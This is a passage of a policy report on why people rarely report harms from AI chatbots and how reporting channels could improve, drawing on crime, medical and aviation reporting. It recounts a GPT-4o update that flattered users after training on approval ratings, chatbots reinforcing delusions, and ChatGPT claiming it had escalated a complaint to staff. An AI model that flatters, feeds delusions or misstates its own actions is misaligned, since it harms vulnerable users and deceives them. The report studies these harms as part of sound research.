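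| Private lawsuits against OpenAI | Suits over alleged harms of every kind | Up to October 2026 | More than a dozen |
| FTC | Complaints alleging delusions or paranoia | Up to August 2025 | 7 |

The last row divided by the first, one in 80,000, is not the share of victims who complain to the government, partly because it's unclear what caused the symptoms.

OpenAI and the FTC identify cases differently. OpenAI's software looks for signs in what people type. The company built its categories to include less severe signals, such as an isolated delusion, but says it began with psychosis and mania. Someone like Brooks, who could hold a normal conversation about everything except his mathematics, might not be among the 560,000. The FTC's complainants describe themselves in their own words. One in North Carolina alleged the theft of more than 240 inventions and a "soulprint", which a clerk could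 reasonably file under intellectual property.

A single form can draw two different groups of people. Morrin and colleagues found that 52 of the 95 people who wrote to the Human Line Project about themselves mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 8 of the 90 accounts by relatives and others. The relatives may have been describing different kinds of cases, or they may not have known about a diagnosis or may have left it out.

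The periods differ as well. The total for the year must lie between 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, and 29 million, if the software flagged entirely new people each week. OpenAI hasn't published anything that would narrow that range.

OpenAI acknowledges that some of the people it flags are false alarms. It also warns that small differences in method can change the estimate a lot, and that later figures may not be comparable.

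The largest gap is still that OpenAI's figure doesn't establish causation, since it includes people who were ill before they first used ChatGPT. The figure also covers users worldwide, while the FTC receives reports mainly from Americans.

Putting numbers on these doubts shows how little the division can tell anyone. Both columns below are guesses, chosen only because neither is absurd.

| | Low guess | High guess |
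|---|---|---|
| Users flagged in one week | 560,000 | 560,000 |
| Share who are American | 10% | 20% |
| Share who are really ill | 25% | 90% |
| Share whose illness ChatGPT caused or worsened | 0.1% | 50% |
| People flagged in a year for each one flagged in a week | 1 | 10 |
| Harmed Americans in a year | 14 | 504,000 |
| Reporting rate, if seven complained that year | 1 in 2 | 1 in 72,000 |

The guesses leave out everyone whom OpenAI's software missed, which would widen the range further.

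The counts are more useful when compared, because we can rank two channels that collect similar stories without knowing how many victims there are. The Human Line, a volunteer project with a web form, collected the 127 North American accounts that the King's College psychiatrists analysed in six months. If about 55% of those described delusions, as in the whole set, the project was receiving around a dozen such accounts a month from that continent. That is roughly fifty times the rate at the FTC, which had been getting about one every four or five months.

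Timing explains some of that gap. The FTC count stops in August 2025, just when the King's College set begins, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that month that stories of "AI psychosis" had recently gone viral. People who read those stories had a name for what had happened to them. The rest of the gap is weaker support for the second view than it first appears, because the Human Line's form asks about exactly this harm and the FTC's doesn't. Supporters of better official channels could argue that the project received more reports because its form was better.

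The table also omits the most important figure, the number of people who wrote to OpenAI, which the company could find quickly by searching its support inbox. The surveys suggest that people who report online harm usually contact the platform first, and several FTC complainants had tried to. If thousands of people have described delusions to OpenAI's support desk, people use official channels much more than the FTC's seven complaints suggest, and the fault lies with whoever reads the messages. If only a few dozen have, the first view has a serious problem.

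### People missing from every count

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew she was depressed, but neither they nor her best friend or therapist knew how bad it was. Months later, the friend looked through Rottenberg's laptop and found a long record of conversations with ChatGPT, which Rottenberg had instructed to act as a therapist named Harry. She had told it about her suicidal thoughts, and it had offered advice and a crisis line number.

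NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* reports that Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue. Her mother, Laura Reiley, is a journalist and made the story public herself. If Reiley had worked in another field, the case might well have stayed in the family, with no complaint or lawsuit to record it. OpenAI was the only organisation that held the conversations before the friend opened the laptop. Of the three views, only log monitoring could have reached Rottenberg while she was alive.

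Other families must have found such records, or never thought to look for them. Rottenberg's parents lived with their daughter and saw her on her phone in the mornings, but they had no idea she was spending hours talking to a chatbot.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents that involved someone under 18, but includes no child's own account. Every case came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and 1,143 came from the OECD's news-based monitor. Jiao and colleagues didn't record which kind of intermediary brought each case to light, so their data can't show which channel works best for children. They want later versions to include that information.

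The collection reflects this effect. A third of its incidents involve the sexualisation or sexual exploitation of children, often through faked images, which are shocking and easy for a reporter to describe. Only 146 are mainly about products that encouraged children to depend on them or mistake them for people. Jiao and colleagues warn against reading these counts as a ranking of what hurts children most.

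Thorn found that 48% of teenagers targeted with deepfake nudes had told a parent or other trusted relative. These reports usually go no further than the family or the school office, because the adults who hear them have no obvious reason to tell an AI company.

Public databases can also record a very large number of people as a single incident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253* covers large-scale mental health crises allegedly linked to ChatGPT. It is dated the day OpenAI published its estimate of hundreds of thousands of people a week. Its only sources are three newspaper or magazine articles and OpenAI's own post, none of them from a user. Some individual cases, such as the 16-year-old boy's death, have their own entries.

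### Who got an answer

Children who report content on social media often get some result. In the Internet Matters survey, two-thirds of those who had reported something were happy with the outcome, although 28% said the platform had never updated them. In Ofcom's smaller group of 119 who had reported harmful content, 62% were happy with how the service dealt with it, and 27% said the service had taken the content down. The share who heard that the service would look into their report rose from 13% before the new duties to 27% after.

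AI users who complained to the FTC got less of a response. The agency told FedScoop that it doesn't respond to each complaint, but uses complaints to decide where to investigate and to warn consumers about trends.

The quickest response on record went to people who complained in public. OpenAI finished releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it had decided that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the hidden instructions that steer the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) links the decision to widespread reports of the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions user feedback and internal signals but not Twitter. The public outcry probably sped up the response,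 but outsiders can't tell by how much.

OpenAI's explanation is evidence against the idea that any easy feedback button is good enough. The company had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the ratings helped weaken the training signal that had been limiting flattery. A small trial also went well because users liked the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway.

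Ratings from the most-used official channel had favored the faulty behavior. A button that records whether people are pleased can't detect harm that they enjoy while it is happening. Brooks had doubts, but he was thrilled for much of those three weeks, and on a good day he would have given a thumbs-up.

People were also describing delusions in those weeks, but they got far less response. Brisson found their posts on Reddit that spring, and a Toronto man who then spoke with Brisson by phone told Futurism that the call was "incredibly validating". One FTC complaint is about an hour-long conversation on 11 April, after which a person in Washington State no longer trusted their own thinking. That was two weeks before the flattering update, so restoring the earlier version couldn't have solved the problem. Brooks's delusion began in May, after the restoration was complete.

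The channel can't explain all of the difference. Anyone at OpenAI could confirm the April fault in a minute by typing in a silly business plan and reading the praise. The complaints also arrived together, right after a launch, and the company had an older model ready to go back to. None of this was true of a delusion that took weeks to build. A viral post about one might have achieved no more than Brooks's emails did, at least until there were many more like it.

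Public pressure doesn't reliably push companies towards safety either. After protests in August 2025, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, the model whose flattery it had to correct that spring.

OpenAI did later act on delusions. After the April episode it promised to block launches over behavior problems such as deception and unreliability, to test specifically for flattery, and to consider letting volunteers try some models early. In October 2025 it announced that it had worked with more than 170 clinicians to change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It had also widened access to crisis lines, added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and started moving sensitive conversations to safer models. It added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models.

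In OpenAI's own tests, an automated grader judged that the new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, compared with 27% for the August version. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable responses. OpenAI deliberately chose hard test cases, so neither figure describes ordinary use. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about what a good response was.

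It isn't possible to tell which channel prompted this work. By October OpenAI had its own logs, months of press coverage, viral posts, a lawsuit over a teenager's death, and whatever had reached its support desk. The mother in Utah had complained to the FTC seven months earlier because she couldn't find a number to call, and none of the changes OpenAI listed in October would have given her one.

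## Why people stay away: effort, futility, fear and shame

Without a survey asking harmed users whom they told and why some avoided official channels, the evidence on motives comes from interviews, opinion polls, and research on crime victims and patients. Academics have measured underreporting in those two groups for decades. People's motives affect which changes are worth funding, because a shorter form helps a lot if someone gave up on a long one, but not if they expect the company to call the police.

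### Effort

Some people would have reported if it had been easier. The mother in Utah looked for a phone number for OpenAI, and researchers who had found flaws asked FLARE-AI's team where to report them. Even after finding a channel, someone in Brooks's position has to choose among thousands of messages and explain how they fit together, possibly while unwell.

Effort seems to be only part of the reason people don't report. In Ofcom's survey, most of the children knew about the reporting tools but few used them, even though a report takes only a few taps. Some of those who didn't presumably thought the problem was too minor to report, and a better form wouldn't change their minds.

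### Futility

*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) reports interviews with 20 long-term users of AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. The researchers recruited all 20 from Reddit communities and interviewed them in November 2025. The few who had tried to report something harmful described being met with blame, hostility or silence.

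One participant's companion on an app called Nomi.AI turned sexual without prompting. They tried customer support and every workaround they could find on Reddit, then deleted the companion after two or three weeks. They had also seen the lead developer tell people who raised problems in companion forums "you must have said it somewhere", or ask whether they had really wanted it. By this account, the developer's side also deleted negative posts and blocked people who were asking in good faith. Technical faults stopped the participant from posting any report, which to an outsider would look the same as having nothing to report.

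A moderator for Replika, another companion app, sent one user what the user called a "wall of legalese" and suggested that the user had probably tried to get round the chatbot's rules. Another user left Nomi.AI because its developers became confrontational with anyone who posted a genuine problem. A ChatGPT user filed a disability discrimination complaint against OpenAI over a safety feature that changed the chatbot's tone when the user expressed a feeling, and more than a month later had heard nothing.

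The forum story seems the most important of these because the dismissal was public. A generic email from a support desk discourages one person, but when a developer tells a user in front of several hundred others that the problem is their own fault, the others also learn what to expect if they complain. People who expect blame have more reason to stay quiet than people who expect no reply.

Eom and colleagues accepted the interview participants' accounts without checking them with the companies. They recruited from communities of people who still liked companions, so they missed users who had quit in disgust. The participants who complained are not the users who stay silent, and the effect on people who only watched is an inference.

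Less attached users could move to a competitor instead. The developer then sees a cancelled subscription but not the reason for it.

An easier form can't convince people that reporting is worthwhile, and it might put more of them off. If a developer gets twice as many reports but sends every reporter the same automatic reply, twice as many people learn that reporting doesn't work.

### Fear of the police

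How realistic was the fear of the Reddit user who thought that the police might find out about their deleted chats?

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews ChatGPT conversations. Software flags conversations that may break the company's rules, and trained staff read the flagged ones in context. They can close the account, and they send a smaller number of cases for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Staff can refer a case even if the user never mentioned a target, a weapon or a time.

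OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). With 900 million weekly users, that is about one referral for every 4.5 million users. Police can also approach the company. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests.

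The risk to someone who has confessed to sadness or strange thoughts is therefore tiny. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI was not then referring self-harm cases to the police, on privacy grounds. But users can't estimate their own risk. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown by outcome or place, or earlier figure for comparison.

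The risk is also much higher for some of the people whose reports matter most. In Moore and colleagues' study, a chatbot went along with the delusion of a man who wanted to kill staff at an AI company. He had a serious harm to report, but it would have been rash to send the transcript to any developer without first talking to a lawyer.

Nobody has shown that referrals reduce reporting, and there are two reasons to doubt that they do. OpenAI already has the conversation, so a report adds little except a human reader. Also, few people know the rules. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, a June 2026 poll of 1,944 American adults, only 25% knew that courts or the police can demand AI chats. Awareness could grow quickly, because OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, and newspapers will report the number of referrals in it.

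### Fear of losing the account or the companion

When OpenAI closes an account, it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, though it does hear appeals. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence, and that repeated endings could lead to a temporary suspension. Teenagers may also worry about their parents finding out. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on similar alerts for suspensions. These alerts are hard to predict. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* cites a finding by the nonprofit Common Sense Media that parents often got alerts late or not at all when teenagers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

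People attached to a companion stand to lose the companion as well as a subscription. One of the users whom Eom and colleagues interviewed described a model change as the companion "being ripped out of my arms". Another, who had spent a stressful week getting a companion back after an update, was always wary of deletion. Both feared the company's decisions in general, and neither told the interviewers that this fear had kept them from reporting anything. James is a clearer case, because he hid his plans from OpenAI for fear of a shutdown.

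These users avoid reporting because of the fix they expect. Someone who reports that a companion has become manipulative may get a safer companion that no longer feels like the same one. The ChatGPT user who complained about the safety feature said it "feels like a punishment". Redesigning the form can't help, because the change these users fear is what reporting is meant to produce. A developer could promise to tell the reporter before changing anything and to let them keep their chat history, but it couldn't honestly promise to leave a harmful product alone.

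### Shame

The evidence of a harmful conversation is usually the conversation itself. Someone reporting a faulty kettle can send a photograph of it, but someone reporting that a chatbot fed a delusion or encouraged self-harm may have to hand over weeks of messages about their marriage, their sexual fantasies or their plan to save the world, in which their own messages look worse than the chatbot's.

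In DuckDuckGo's poll, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. The share was 43% among parents and 56% among people who called themselves AI enthusiasts. DuckDuckGo makes privacy products, including a chat service that competes with ChatGPT, and it didn't weight the results to match the population. The question is also broad, since people often keep things from colleagues. Even if the true figure is half as large, many people have chatbot transcripts that they wouldn't want people they know to see.

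Companion users can face stigma before they have any harm to report. One user told Eom and colleagues that they had posted a screenshot of an ordinary interaction and deleted it within two hours because of the abuse. That user had received death threats and rape threats, and knew a woman who had been sent harassing letters at home. Another participant, a therapist, said their own support group had called them "double-crazy". People who expect this reaction from strangers probably don't expect much better from a support desk.

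Shame about using chatbots in general seems rare, though. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that only 3% of people who don't use chatbots gave fear of being judged as a major reason, while 85% said it wasn't a reason. It also found that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship. If shame deters people from reporting, it probably does so mostly within those groups, which are small but include many of the people at risk of the worst harm.

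A form can help a little here by not requiring a transcript, as the Human Line's form for relatives does. The developer then has less information, unless the reporter lets it look up the conversation, in which case a stranger still reads it.

### Distrust

Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of American adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Fifty-nine percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Only 5% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the government, and 8% in the companies.

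People who avoid the developer may not go to a regulator instead, since the public trusts the regulator slightly less. Trust in the government also depends on party. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans without confidence in it fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. The timing suggests that people were judging whoever held the White House, so a federal complaints desk might lose credibility with one party's supporters each time the presidency changes parties.

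But distrust of AI companies hasn't stopped people from signing up for chatbots and telling them secrets. In the same survey, the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 23% in early 2024 to 44% in February 2026, although Pew changed the question slightly. Over roughly the same period, the share with little or no confidence in AI companies stayed at 59%. Some of the companion users whom Eom and colleagues interviewed knew the privacy risks well and had resigned themselves to them. Distrust could still stop people from *reporting*, since a report offers them much less than a chatbot does, but a poll about confidence can't show whether it does.

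### What crime victims say

AI has no equivalent of the US National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a large sample of households about crimes against them, whether or not anyone told the police. When a crime went unreported, the survey asks the victim why.

Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Victimizations Not Reported to the Police, 2006-2010* (2012) gives the most important reason in each unreported violent crime:

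| Most important reason | Share of unreported violent crimes |
|---|---|
| Dealt with it another way, or a personal matter | 34% |
| Not important enough | 18% |
| Police would not or could not help | 16% |
| Fear of reprisal, or of getting the offender in trouble | 13% |
| Other, or no single reason | 18% |

Futility and fear together account for less than a third. The largest group had taken the matter to another official or handled it privately. For AI incidents, that would mean turning to a school, an employer, a doctor or a family. The fourth row combines fear for oneself with reluctance to harm the other party, two motives that also appear among companion users.

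The reasons for not reporting crime rank similarly in newer figures from New Zealand. The most common was that the crime was too trivial, followed by a feeling that the police couldn't have done anything, according to the NZ Herald. Victims of violent and sexual crimes also mentioned shame, humiliation and fear of making things worse.

Reporting rates vary widely by type of crime. In the United States in 2024, victims or others reported 73% of robberies to the police but only 24% of rapes and sexual assaults, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*. In New Zealand, people reported about 8% of sexual assaults and 9% of fraud and cybercrime to the police, according to the charity Victim Support. The fraud figure is more relevant to AI. Fraud victims rarely have to fear an attacker in their own home, but they have been fooled, much like a person emerging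 from a chatbot delusion. Reports to AI companies may well over-represent billing disputes and under-represent delusions, as the FTC's files already seem to.

Most crimes can go unreported even where most people trust the police. In 2025, 69% of New Zealanders had trust and confidence in the police, but people reported only a quarter of crimes to them, according to the Otago Daily Times article *Fewer crime victims, annual survey shows*.

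American data also suggest that stated reasons shouldn't be taken at face value. Victims who didn't report a violent crime were twice as likely in 2010 as in 1994 to say this was because they thought the police wouldn't or couldn't help. Zachary Powell, who analysed the survey over a longer period, found that since the mid-2000s victims have been twice as likely to name the police as their main reason. But he also found that reporting rates had stayed constant for 30 years. If distrust of the police were the main reason victims didn't report, reporting should have fallen as that distrust doubled. Perhaps other motives faded at the same time, or perhaps people who were never going to report now give interviewers a different explanation.

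The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank that favours immigration, found that between 2017 and 2023 violent crimes against immigrants to the United States were reported to the police 15% more often than those against people born in the country. For noncitizens, who have the most to fear, the difference was 18%. The figures come from a government survey, which the most frightened people may refuse to answer, and they predate the mass deportations that began in 2025. Even so, the argument that police referrals scare AI users away is no more plausible on its face than the argument that fear keeps immigrants from going to the police.

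Victims got help from a service provider other than the police in only 8% of violent crimes in 2024, while the police heard about almost half. That should temper hopes for trusted intermediaries, because victim services in America have had decades to build up, while AI support groups have had about two years.

### The Milwaukee dispute

People's stated reasons are weak evidence, so some researchers have looked at what people do after an institution's misconduct becomes public. In October 2004, off-duty police officers in Milwaukee beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man, and a newspaper published the story the following February. Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016), in *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, compared emergency calls before and after publication, controlling for crime levels and earlier calling patterns. They estimated that the story led to about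 22,200 fewer calls over more than a year, with the largest drop in Black neighbourhoods.

If that is right, a scandal about how a company treats people who report could silence many others. Zoorob (2020), in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, disputed the result and traced it to a single extreme week, the last in the data, 47 weeks after the story appeared. The original method fitted a trend to all the weeks after publication, so an extreme value at the end could tilt the whole trend and change the estimated drop at the start. Without that week, Zoorob found no statistically significant fall in calls. He also found none using methods that concentrated on the weeks close to publication, whether in Black neighbourhoods, white neighbourhoods or the city as a whole.

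Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk replied in the same issue of the *American Sociological Review* and stood by their finding. Zoorob's criticism of the size of the effect seems to me hard to answer, since a drop of 22,200 calls ought to be visible in the raw weekly counts, and he showed that those were stable around the time of the story. But one story in one city can't settle whether scandals ever deter people from calling.

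The number of emergency calls depends on how much crime there is as well as on how willing people are to call. In *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-Profile Acts of Police Violence*, Ang and colleagues accounted for this by comparing calls with gunshots detected by microphones. After the murder of George Floyd in 2020, gunshots rose across several large American cities while emergency calls fell. The pandemic and the protests were disrupting both, so the cause is uncertain, but this is a much better measure of willingness to call than call counts alone. AI developers already have comparable data. OpenAI could divide the number of people who report a delusion by the number whose conversations its software flags, and watch whether the ratio falls after bad publicity or after it publishes the next count of police referrals.

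### Side effects that doctors don't report

In medicine, most side effects seem to go unreported, even though the people who could report them have hardly any fear of the police or of losing anything. *Under-reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the side effects reported to official schemes with the number that had probably occurred. In the median study, 94% went unreported. Most of these schemes relied on doctors, who know the form exists, have a professional duty to patients and don't have to describe their own private lives.

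Health professionals who don't report adverse drug reactions have mundane reasons. Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and Figueiras (2009) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals in *Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*. The belief that only serious reactions need reporting appeared in 95% of the studies, procrastination and lack of time or interest in 77%, and fear of looking ridiculous for reporting a mere suspicion in 72%. The beliefs that one report makes no difference and that nobody can tell whether the drug was responsible each appeared in 67%.

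Each of these reasons also applies to AI, especially the last, because a user who was already depressed can't know how much the chatbot contributed. Patients give slightly different reasons for not reporting. In *Factors Affecting Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Al Dweik and colleagues (2017) found poor awareness of reporting schemes, confusion about who should report, difficult procedures and a lack of feedback.

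Obstacles such as ignorance and procrastination are enough to suppress most reports, which supports the case for removing those obstacles from official channels. But Britain has had a simple reporting card for doctors since 1964, and short forms haven't solved underreporting. Doctors seem to doubt that an uncertain, moderately bad case is worth somebody's time. A developer could easily address that doubt by putting two or three examples of borderline reports at the top of its form and saying that it wants reports like these.

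### People who avoid being on record

Some people avoid institutions that keep records on them. *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (Brayne, 2014) used two American surveys, of 15,170 and 8,894 people, to compare those who had been stopped by police, arrested, convicted or incarcerated with those who had not. The first group was less likely to deal with hospitals, banks, formal employers and schools, but no less likely to take part in churches or civic groups, which generally don't keep files that the police could use.

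That contrast is the best part of the study because people with a criminal record differ from others in many ways. If they were just poorer or less sociable, we would expect them to skip church too. Brayne's data can't rule out other explanations, such as employers turning them away, but the pattern fits avoidance well.

For AI reporting, it suggests that a group with a history of trouble with the authorities might talk to a congregation or a peer group but avoid any form that asks for a name, an email address and a transcript. Yet people confide in chatbots, which keep more complete files than any hospital. DuckDuckGo's 25% may explain why. Most users don't think of a chat window as keeping records, but they can see immediately that a complaint form does.

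### What an easier form can fix

| Cause | Effect of an easier form | What else might work |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Removes much of it | Letting relatives report |
| Doubt that the harm counts | Helps if it invites uncertain cases | Published examples |
| Futility | None, or negative if replies stay generic | An answer that names an outcome |
| Fear of police or a ban | None | Clear limits on how the company uses a report |
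| Fear of losing a companion | None | Notice before changes, and a copy of the chats |
| Shame | Some, if the transcript is optional | A recipient who has been through it |
| Distrust | None | A recipient outside the company |

The crime and medical evidence suggests that the first two rows explain much of why people don't report. The other rows probably matter more for people who were badly hurt, as the low reporting rates for sexual assault and fraud imply. Nobody has tested this for AI, so a developer that improved only its reporting form might receive many more reports but still few about delusions.

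### Ranking the causes

A survey could start with people who are easy to reach, such as members of support groups, patients whose notes mention a chatbot, and Reddit users who answer an open invitation, though it would miss those who have told nobody. It should first ask whether people looked for a way to report, found one, and started or abandoned a report, and only then ask why. Someone who never looked can't have been put off by the number of fields on a form, even if they later give that as their reason. Relatives should answer separately, since they are spared most of the shame and have no fear of losing a companion.

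A developer could get a much firmer answer by extending the trial of an easier form, so that it randomly varied four features:

- a short form or the existing one;
- a promise that a person will reply with an outcome within a week, or no promise;
- a plain statement of when a report can lead to a ban or a call to the police, or no statement;
- an optional transcript or a compulsory one.

Combining the four features in every possible way would give 16 versions, but one experiment could test all four at once because each feature would still be shown to half the users. Suppose, hypothetically, that the existing form brings in 10 serious reports per million users a month. With 16 million users, under 2% of ChatGPT's weekly total, each half would file about 80 reports a month. A feature that raised reporting by half would increase that to 120 in the half that had it, and chance alone would rarely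 produce a gap that wide.

The developer would have to keep every promise it tested, including the reply within a week, so the experiment would cost more in staff than in software. The statement about the police is the most likely to backfire, because a user who had never thought about referrals might learn of them from the reporting page and close it. A developer that found this happening would have to choose between being open about referrals and receiving more reports.

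## Whether anonymity, independence and replies bring people in

A user who fears a ban or a visit from the police risks neither by reporting if the recipient can't tell who sent the report. Anonymity looks like an easy way to relieve fear and shame, because a developer can apparently offer it by deleting the name and email fields from a form. It is harder to find out whether anonymity, independent recipients or prompt replies bring in people who would otherwise say nothing. The best evidence comes from aviation, where American officials have changed the terms of reporting several times since 1968.

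### Who knows the sender

People often use "anonymous" and "confidential" interchangeably, but a confidential report, such as a named account sent to the Human Line Project, relies on the recipient's promise not to pass the name on. A court order, a leak or a new policy can still expose the name. The recipient of an anonymous report has no name to give away, but can't ask questions, check the story or send help.

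Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting in nine other industries, note that people fear identification even when a system is anonymous. Someone who reports a chatbot to its developer has good reason to. Suppose Brooks had left out his name and pasted a few paragraphs of his conversation into OpenAI's web form. The company could still have found him through any of these:

- His login. Anything a user sends from inside the app comes from an account, which usually includes an email address and sometimes a phone number or a payment card. A link to a shared chat leads back to the account that made it.
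- His device. Opening a web form reveals an internet address, which points to a provider and a rough location. A screenshot may also show a profile picture, or a friend's message at the top of the screen.
- His words. The developer has the original conversation, so it can search its records for any sentence the reporter quotes, and one unusual sentence is enough.
- His story. Suppose his report mentioned the Toronto area, recruiting, an eight-year-old son and 14 hours a day of chatting. Suppose also that one ChatGPT user in 200 lives there, one in 300 is a recruiter, one in 30 has a child that age, and one in 1,000 chats that much. These shares are invented, and the calculation treats them as independent. Of 900 million users, the four facts together would leave an average of half a person, so anyone who fitted would probably be the only one.

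Removing names from long records of what people typed has previously failed to keep them anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published its users' searches with numbers in place of names, and New York Times reporters soon traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia.

A regulator or charity can't search OpenAI's records, so it is much less able than OpenAI to identify a user from a quoted passage. The user loses that protection if the recipient forwards the passage to OpenAI. The recipient could instead keep the transcript and tell OpenAI only the month, the model and the behavior, for example that in May 2025 ChatGPT claimed to have passed a complaint to human staff. OpenAI could then search all its conversations for the same claim, and the reporter would be one of however many users the search found.

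### A case number and a return inbox

A recipient can also exchange messages with someone whose name it never learns. In 2019, New York's attorney general opened a portal that allows this, mainly for company insiders. According to Lowenstein Sandler (2019), a law firm, the sender first downloads Tor, software that passes internet traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers so that the receiving site can't see where it came from. After filing, the sender gets a unique code to use in any further correspondence with the office about the complaint.

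A developer or charity could copy the code and do without Tor, which few distressed people would install, if it deleted reporters' IP addresses as they arrived. The reporter could then log in a week later, see that someone had read the report, and answer questions about dates or the model.

This design only works if the sender comes back. A sender who has lost the code or is in hospital won't come back, and the recipient can't tell either of them from someone who has lost interest.

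### Information escrow

Some people would speak up if they knew they weren't the only one. An information escrow is a neutral party that holds reports and releases each one only when a condition is met, usually that somebody else has named the same source, so nobody has to come forward first.

Callisto, an American nonprofit, built an escrow for students who had been sexually assaulted. According to Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*, a student could write a report that the college would receive only if another student named the same attacker. Callisto says that 15% of the entries in a later two-year pilot found a match. A law firm's article, *Callisto*, puts the figure at about one in 40 of the survivors who opted into matching. The two may cover different periods, but by either figure most entries go a long time without a match.

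The person running an allegation escrow can see everything submitted to it, so someone who has been assaulted has to trust that person a great deal. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) describes a cryptographic version that doesn't depend on trusting any single party. Each person chooses in advance how many others must make a matching allegation before the system reveals their identity. The paper includes security proofs and a working prototype.

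Escrow should work better for reports about products than for reports about people, because a faulty product has many more victims. If a man has assaulted five students and each has a 5% chance of making an entry, a student who makes one has a 19% chance of matching at least one of the other four. If a chatbot has harmed 10,000 users in the same way and each has only a 0.1% chance of making an entry, a match is practically certain. A user who required ten matching entries from others would have only a slightly better than even chance of getting them.

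An escrow for AI incidents would have difficulty deciding which reports match. Two students can name the same man, but everyone harmed by ChatGPT names ChatGPT, so the software would have to match behavior that people describe in different words. Holding reports until enough of them match is also a bad idea when the product is still harming others. The escrow could pass on each account immediately, without the name, and withhold only the person's identity until enough others had come forward. The user would then at least learn that it had happened to other people, which may matter more than anonymity to someone who thinks they alone were foolish enough to believe a chatbot.

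### How pilots report their mistakes

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline warned its own pilots, but there was no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

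United Airlines had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that its crews found the wording confusing, and the FAA replied that it didn't know what to do with the information. This account comes from Linda Connell, who later ran the reporting system set up afterwards, in *Safety through confidentiality*, published by the pilots' association AOPA. Brooks's emails had a similar result.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976. The FAA accepted that its power to fine pilots and suspend their licences would discourage them from reporting, so it asked NASA to receive the reports instead. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules.

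1. Filing. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else fills in a NASA form. One strip of it carries their name and contact details.
2. Screening. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the accident investigators, with a copy of both to the FAA. These reports keep their names. Urgent hazards go to the FAA and others quickly, without names.
3. Analysis. At least two analysts read each report, AOPA says, and they may phone the reporter with questions.
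4. Removing identities. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Analysts then delete whatever could identify the reporter or anyone else involved. They even disguise the places, which is why so many incidents in the public database happen at "Airport ZZZ".
5. Protection. The FAA can still find that the reporter broke a rule, but it won't fine them or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent, it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and the FAA hasn't found them in violation in the past five years. They must also prove that they filed within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.
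6. Publication. NASA sends alerts to whoever can fix a hazard, puts a selection of reports in a public database, and prints extracts in a monthly newsletter.

A pilot's report to NASA is confidential for a few days and anonymous after that. An FAA regulation also forbids the agency to use the reports in enforcement, so pilots don't have to rely on its goodwill. Both agencies say NASA has never exposed a reporter.

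### What happened when the terms changed

Aviation has tried several combinations of who receives reports and how reporters are protected. The early history comes mainly from Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), a law journal article about whether the promise of immunity was essential.

| Period | Recipient | Protection from penalties | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1971 | FAA | Withdrawn after about a year | Fell so far that the FAA gave up |
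| 1975–1976 | FAA | Some | None in the first six months |
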